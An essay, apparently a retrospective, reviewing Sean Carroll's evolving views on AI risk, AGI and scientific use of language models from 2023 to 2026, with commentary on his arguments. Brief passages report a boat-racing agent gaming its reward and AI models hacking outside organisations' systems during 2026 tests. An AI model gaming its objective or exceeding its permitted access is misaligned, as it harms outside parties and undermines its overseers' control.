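### The pause letter

Carroll ended his answer to Falk by discussing the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published in March 2023. The letter called on AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Carroll thought this was impractical because nobody could get everyone in the world to pause. He also noted that some of the well-known signatories were still "going great guns" at AI research to beat their competitors. He didn't name them, but the description fits Elon Musk, who set up a new AI company the same month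 the letter was published.

Later in the episode, Jason Ricciardi asked about the letter's advantages and drawbacks, and how a worldwide pause might ideally work. Carroll sympathized with the letter's call for care, but it sounded "hopeless" to him to politely ask labs to stop while they were competing for money and the advantage of being first. He also said he had no idea what the right approach was.

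Carroll criticized the idea of people pausing "all their research," but the letter asked only for a halt to training the most powerful systems, which few organizations could afford to do. Carroll himself told another supporter, David Wych, that universities lacked the resources of companies like Google and Microsoft. The letter also asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. It pointed out that societies had already held back other technologies, such as human cloning.

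Even so, Carroll's prediction was correct. The labs didn't adopt the pause, and governments didn't impose one. That shows how hard it was to get agreement, but not whether a pause would have helped. Aaronson also criticized the letter, but was more interested in what a pause would achieve. He asked why it should last six months instead of six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume.

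### Why do the experts disagree?

In Mindscape's November 2023 AMA, Falk asked why AI experts reach such different conclusions about the risks. He suggested that expertise in the technology might not bring expertise in its dangers, and that people might react differently to low-probability risks. Carroll agreed with both explanations and thought the first almost obvious. He said that many new technologies have had consequences their inventors didn't intend, and that perhaps nobody is an expert in the risks of AI. He also suspected that the field attracts people whose predispositions don't always go with good judgment about risk. He thought they easily treat AI as human, and gave the example of a Google employee who lost his job after claiming that a chatbot was sentient.

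Carroll compared AI researchers to the physicists who helped build the atomic bomb but, in his view, "were not great" at working out its implications. Some of them, however, served on a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck, which correctly warned in June 1945 that a surprise attack with the bomb could start a nuclear arms race and that the United States could not rely on keeping its lead. His doubt about experts' foresight also applies to AI researchers who say there is nothing to fear, so it is no reason to side with them.

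Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) offers another explanation, that public warnings hide battles between factions with different motives. Some people worry about far-future dangers, some worry about today's chatbots and deepfakes, and some are thinking about revenue. This helps explain why they talk past one another, but an argument may be sound whatever its author's motives.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether discussion would bring people's views closer together. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in short-term prediction, was 0.38 percent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025,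 while the AI specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. This suggests that knowing the technology helps with part of the question, though it doesn't settle who is right about extinction.

### God-like machines and nearer harms

Carroll returned to extinction at the end of the solo episode. He acknowledged that even a small chance of losing the whole human race matters a great deal, but he called the argument that such a chance exists "just kind of nonsense." As he summarized it, people will soon build a machine with God-like intelligence, they won't be able to outsmart it, and it will therefore do whatever it wants. He replied that it is wrongheaded to think of LLMs in terms of intelligence, values and goals.

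That reply addresses the systems of 2023, but the argument concerns later, more capable ones, which Carroll accepted might be very different. Other answers suggest that he also doubted that a machine could have a kind of intelligence entirely beyond people's. In May 2023 he told Andrew Goldstein that humans had probably passed a threshold beyond which they can understand anything understandable, even if machines might think of it first. In the September 2024 AMA, he doubted that there are levels above consciousness and drew a loose analogy with computers: once a machine can calculate anything calculable, improvements make it faster or more accurate but don't give it a new kind of ability.

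Even if Carroll is right about the threshold, speed and accuracy can be decisive. A chess player may fully understand a computer's winning moves after seeing them and still lose every game.

Carroll thought other harms deserved more attention because they were already happening. He mentioned misinformation and fakery, along with systems that help decide whether people are ill, deserve parole, or should get a job or health insurance. He said these systems are usually pretty good but make mistakes. He expected regulating them well to make an existential disaster much less likely, because people would get better at controlling AI.

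Some of that experience should carry over, such as independent testing and clear responsibility for errors. But regulators often improve rules after something has gone wrong, and nobody can do that after an extinction. One listener argued on the episode page that risk doesn't have to mean "we will all die." The listener thought human control shrinks as AI becomes more capable, so developers should have to show guarantees, as they do with other fundamental technologies.

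### Asimov's laws and the 2026 incidents

In the September 2024 AMA, Steve Welton asked what laws Carroll would give to sentient androids. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Carroll pointed out that Asimov's robot stories are about these laws failing, and he thought very general rules tend to fail. For example, a robot told to make people happy might strap them to tables and drug them. Carroll offered no laws of his own, but he recommended being "very, very specific" about what robots should do.

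His example is the same kind of failure that Russell had illustrated with King Midas. Being specific doesn't always prevent it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which is a specific goal. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race, even though the boat caught fire and crashed into others. Narrow instructions limit the damage a machine can do, but they also limit its usefulness, and companies now sell AI agents largely because the agents can work out the details themselves.

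In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed that their AI models had broken into outside organizations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a September 2026 assessment, the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

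These incidents show that an agent can do harm its developers didn't intend without hating anyone or wanting to survive, and that safety can depend on something as ordinary as a network setting. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. The models were doing hacking tasks that people had given them, and breaking into a computer system is very different from holding on to power while people try to take it back. The damage was also far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth step.

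## Did Carroll's views change by 2025, and how have they held up?

By 2025 Carroll was using large language models in his research and had become very worried about how carelessly people were using them. He still denied that the models had motives, and he no longer thought AGI was a meaningful goal. Results from 2026 count against some of what he said in 2023 about the models' limits, but have little bearing on his claim that they think differently from people.

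Carroll had set out his earlier position in *AI Thinks Different*, a solo Mindscape episode from November 2023. He called claims that AGI was close "completely wrong," but put AI's eventual impact somewhere between that of smartphones and that of electricity.

### A lasting change in how people live

In March 2024 Carroll released another solo episode, "The Coming Transition in How Humanity Lives," which covered AI along with the internet, biological engineering and climate change. He asked whether the pace of change would level off, continue smoothly or reach a singularity.

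In mathematics, a growing quantity reaches a singularity when it becomes infinite at a finite time. A quantity that doubles every ten years becomes enormous but is still finite at every date. If its growth rate is proportional to the square of its size, however, it follows a curve like 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity as the time t approaches a fixed date T. No real population or economy can do that, so a trend that fits such a curve has to depart from it before T. Carroll took seriously the possibility of a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing, after which human life would settle into a new equilibrium.

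He could expect this and still reject AGI because he thought the change would come from several technologies together. He was thinking in decades, so it is too early to say whether he was right. In Mindscape's May 2025 AMA, he recalled the episode and said that new technologies can do good but also let a small number of people squeeze extra value out of the world.

In Mindscape's May 2024 AMA, Zach McKinney asked which human mental abilities would be most worth cultivating in an economy full of AI, and how much effort people should put into skills that machines can already match. Carroll's answers a year later suggest that one such ability is knowing a subject well enough to ask good questions and notice a bad answer.

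### Could training "invent intelligence"?

Carroll made his largest concession on how the models work in the February 2025 AMA. He allowed that training might lead a model to "invent intelligence" and a model of the world, but said the remaining errors were the kind to expect if this had not happened. In 2023 he had thought this would be remarkable and had seen no reason to believe it. He now considered it a real possibility, though he still leaned against it.

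The argument from errors is weaker than it sounds. An error counts against a world model only to the extent that it is more likely without one. Suppose that systems with no world model make a certain mistake nine times in ten, and systems with a patchy world model make it six times in ten. Someone who is 50 percent confident that a system has no world model should become only 60 percent confident after seeing the mistake.

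Carroll described a similar trap in Mindscape's June 2025 AMA, when a supporter asked about the argument that the fine-tuning of physical laws for life points to God. He complained that people who use the argument pick one feature of the world that God would explain without asking what else they should expect to see if God existed. By the same standard, someone who thinks LLMs have no world model should also expect them to rarely solve long, unfamiliar problems correctly, so the models' successes count as evidence too.

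In another answer in the June episode, Carroll responded to Alex DuBrow's suggestion that people never have direct access to the objective world, only to a model in the brain. Carroll asked why anyone needs direct access. Physicists have never directly observed a quark inside a proton, but they worked out what they would observe if quarks were there, looked for it, and found it. The same reasoning applies to the indirect access that text gives an LLM. But Carroll stressed that people test their models by acting, as babies do when they pull on things to see what happens. A system that only reads text can't do this, but one that runs programs and gets the results back can do some of it.

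### "Use them, but don't trust them"

In May 2025 Ramy Fishler asked whether Carroll used AI tools professionally. Carroll said he switched between OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, had no favorite, and couldn't keep track of the models' names. He found them by far most useful for learning new subjects. A textbook author has to guess what will confuse readers, he said, but a person can tell an AI what they find confusing. When he read about an unfamiliar area of mathematics, for example, he could ask why a result mattered, which specialists might find too obvious to explain.

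Carroll had recently asked a model whether light traveling to Earth from a distant galaxy passes through more dark matter within that galaxy and our own, or in the space between them. Dark matter is much denser inside galaxies, but the distance between them is far greater. The model set up the calculation. Carroll didn't necessarily believe the answer, but he now had a method he could check.

He also asked whether anyone had already tried ideas he was considering. One was a possible explanation of the Hubble tension, a disagreement between measurements of how fast the universe is expanding. The model pointed him to a paper that did something similar but not identical. He called the newest models' ability to cite sources a major leap forward, because he had always complained that nobody could tell when an AI was making things up.

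Carroll never asked the models to solve equations, since that was where he most needed to be sure there were no mistakes. He found it "bizarre and crazy" that some scientists let AI write papers they didn't even read. His rule was much the same as in November 2022, when he said he would use AI to find pointers and check any calculation, but the models now gave him more that was worth checking.

Joseph Ely thought AI might be the biggest cognitive phase transition in human history, because curious people could now learn about anything in a way that suited them. Carroll agreed that AI was hugely influential for such people, but he wasn't sure how many people are devoted to learning new things. He said many just want AI to replace their own thinking. He also noted that it helps to know something about a subject already. That is a problem for education, because beginners, who have the most to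 learn, are the least able to spot mistakes.

A month later Carroll described testing ChatGPT, using a model he thought was o3, on a question he already had an answer to. A supporter called Chris A had asked why the tracks that particles leave in a cloud chamber don't violate the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. The track shows where the particle went, and its curve in a magnetic field reveals the momentum. ChatGPT gave about four answers, and Carroll judged the response halfway right.

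His own answer was that the track is far too wide to conflict with the uncertainty principle, and a short calculation supports him. The minimum uncertainty in momentum is ħ/(2Δx), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and Δx is the uncertainty in position. For a track a tenth of a millimeter wide, this is about a billionth of the momentum of an electron with a million electronvolts of energy, and nobody measures the curve of a track that accurately. ChatGPT had also argued that the track records a series of positions, and that people infer the momentum from these rather than strictly measuring it. Carroll wasn't sure whether that was right. "Use them, but don't trust them," he concluded. That advice can be hard to follow, since even Carroll, an expert in quantum mechanics, was left unsure about one of the answers.

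Carroll was also concerned about the people whose work made the models possible. In the June episode, Graham Snowden quoted the singer Elton John, who had attacked the British government's plans on AI and copyright and said that a machine can't write anything with a soul in it. Carroll rejected the claim about machines because "we are machines basically," though of a very different kind from current AI. But he agreed that AI companies were profiting from artists' work without paying for it. He said developers had trained video generators on the work of directors, screenwriters and actors, who could legitimately ask for a share. He had no objection to training on material in the public domain.

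### AGI as the wrong target

In the June episode, Fred Brunner asked what test would convince Carroll that an AI system had reached AGI. Carroll said he didn't think there was such a thing as AGI. He thought abilities were too varied to fit the single level of intelligence that people imagine humans have and computers either will or won't reach. A computer can be far better than people at chess, while some language models still had trouble subtracting three-digit numbers with decimal points. He wanted people to appreciate programs for what they are good at instead of testing them against humans. He added that computers might someday become better than people at everything.

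This differs from his 2023 position. To say that AGI was far away, he needed some idea of what it would be. Now that he says there is no such thing, he is making no forecast, so new results can't easily prove him wrong. His closing remark matters more in practice, because if machines do become better than people at everything, workers and governments will face the same problems whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

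The new position also fits poorly with an answer he had given half an hour earlier. Eric Dovigi had asked whether biology determines which species can develop mathematics, and Carroll guessed that there is "some kind of threshold" beyond which a creature becomes a logical thinker and can do many different things. He called this an uneducated guess, but it is close to the idea of general intelligence that he later rejected.

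Carroll still disliked describing AI in human terms, though he sounded more resigned to it. Scott Collins asked why researchers write about models' "deception," "goals" and "motivation," and whether companies found it profitable to conjure up a threat of AGI. Carroll doubted that the companies were doing this. He suggested that they make their products sound human because it helps to sell them, and that people naturally use words they already have. He said a new vocabulary might be more rigorous, but very few people would make the effort.

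### Convenience and safety

Carroll's tone changed most when he talked about control. In May 2025 Charles E. Grant asked whether people worried too much about AI taking over the world for its own purposes and too little about other people using it for political control and disinformation. Carroll was inclined to say yes. He was "not that worried" about a takeover, because he thought people were attributing motivations and agency to AI that it didn't really have, but he was very worried about other problems.

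Carroll had recently heard about AI systems that talk to each other and have internet access. One might suggest opening a Twitter account and posting, and the other would do it. He said that motivation had nothing to do with it. He compared it to a person pointing a gun and then letting it fire itself, and he thought this lack of control could plausibly lead to terrible things.

He then told a story from the physicist Marc Kamionkowski. When Kamionkowski was a professor at Columbia University, the head of campus security visited the physics department, and someone complained that a door was locked when people needed to use it. The security chief replied that convenience always comes at the expense of security. Carroll thought the same was true of AI and that people were choosing convenience. His example was OpenAI, which had begun as a nonprofit devoted to safety and, he said, was now working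 its hardest not to be safe. He expected people to hand over control of valuable things because it was easy and to leave safety for later.

This brought him closer to Stuart Russell's position than he had been in 2020, when he associated superintelligence with a machine that knows what it is doing and wants to do it. He now thought that a system with no wants could do terrible harm once people stopped supervising it. The break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026 fit this description quite well.

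In the same episode, Nandi Nobell asked whether climate change and rogue AI put consciousness itself at risk of permanent eradication. "Well, sure," Carroll said. He thought people should take unlikely disasters seriously, but that it is very hard to judge how likely they are, and that nobody should drastically change society over a risk that no one else finds convincing. He therefore recommended relatively small and manageable actions, starting with nearer dangers such as AI spreading disinformation or taking control of crucial infrastructure or weapons. If people couldn't control those, he saw little point in worrying about AI taking over the world. He thought that trying to control them would also teach people how large the bigger risks were.

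He was more willing to consider extinction here than in May 2023, when he dismissed researchers' estimates of the risk. But the nearer dangers he lists overlap with the bigger ones. An AI that controls infrastructure and weapons already has much of what it would need for a takeover, so those nearer dangers are a reason to act before that happens.

In another answer that month, Carroll treated expert warnings about democracy differently from those about AI. He put the odds of democracy failing in the United States over the next four years below 50 percent but in double digits, compared with less than one in a thousand under an ordinary presidency. He argued that non-experts should by default give a lot of weight to the opinions of many experts, and said that hundreds of political scientists were alarmed. He added that this was "not like the risk of super intelligent AI," because the risk to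 democracy was highly probable.

There is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, since political scientists can study many failed democracies but have no series of human extinctions to examine. But Carroll didn't explain how he arrived at his figures for democracy, though he had asked the AI researchers to explain theirs in 2023. He evidently found a rough number useful for deciding how urgently to act.

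### The 2023 claims beside the results of 2026

In 2023 Carroll suggested that LLMs might lack the insight that cutting-edge science needs because they learn from what people have already written. In mathematics this has turned out to be wrong. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI." Carroll had said only "maybe," so he was less wrong than someone who had ruled such results out.

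Khanna's team described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. This fits Carroll's prediction that a scientist working with a good AI would do better than a scientist alone, and his advice to check everything. But in 2025 he had pictured the scientist doing the original thinking while the AI filled gaps in the scientist's knowledge, and in this paper the AI came up with the main ideas.

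The ARC-AGI-3 test bears on a different claim, that models succeed only where familiar patterns of words lead them to the answer. Carroll had looked for this weakness with his puzzles in 2023. In ARC-AGI-3, a system must work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored below 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The difference shows that the software around a model still matters a great deal, but even the lower score is hard to explain if the claim is true.

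Whether Carroll was right to call claims about AGI "completely wrong" depends on what the people making them meant by AGI. If they meant broad ability, he was much too confident, because within three years AI systems could do many things he had given as reasons for doubt. If AGI also requires human-like feelings and tendencies, as he then thought, these abilities don't affect his claim. A correct proof also doesn't show whether the system that found it reasoned as a mathematician would.

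His range for AI's impact, from smartphones to electricity, is so wide that it would be hard for him to be wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, a reach already comparable to that of a popular consumer technology. Electricity took decades to change how factories, homes and cities worked. The first commercial power stations opened in 1882, but American factories saw their large productivity gains only in the 1920s. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Carroll's lower bound looks safe, but it is too early to say whether AI will pass the upper one.

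### Carroll in 2026

AI kept coming up in the AMAs after 2025, sometimes in more personal ways. In the June 2026 AMA, Dennis Michael (Mike) Briggs asked how Carroll would feel about being deepfaked 40 years after his death, like the physicist Richard Feynman.

In August 2026 Carroll interviewed Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist who argues that LLMs and humans are cognitive cousins, which directly challenges the view in Carroll's 2023 solo episode. Carroll didn't necessarily agree with him, but he had said in June 2025 that he mostly chooses guests he wants to learn from, not people he just wants to debate. The two views are also closer than they sound, because cousins can still differ in ways that matter. Sripada could be right about how the models reason while Carroll is right that they don't get hungry or bored.
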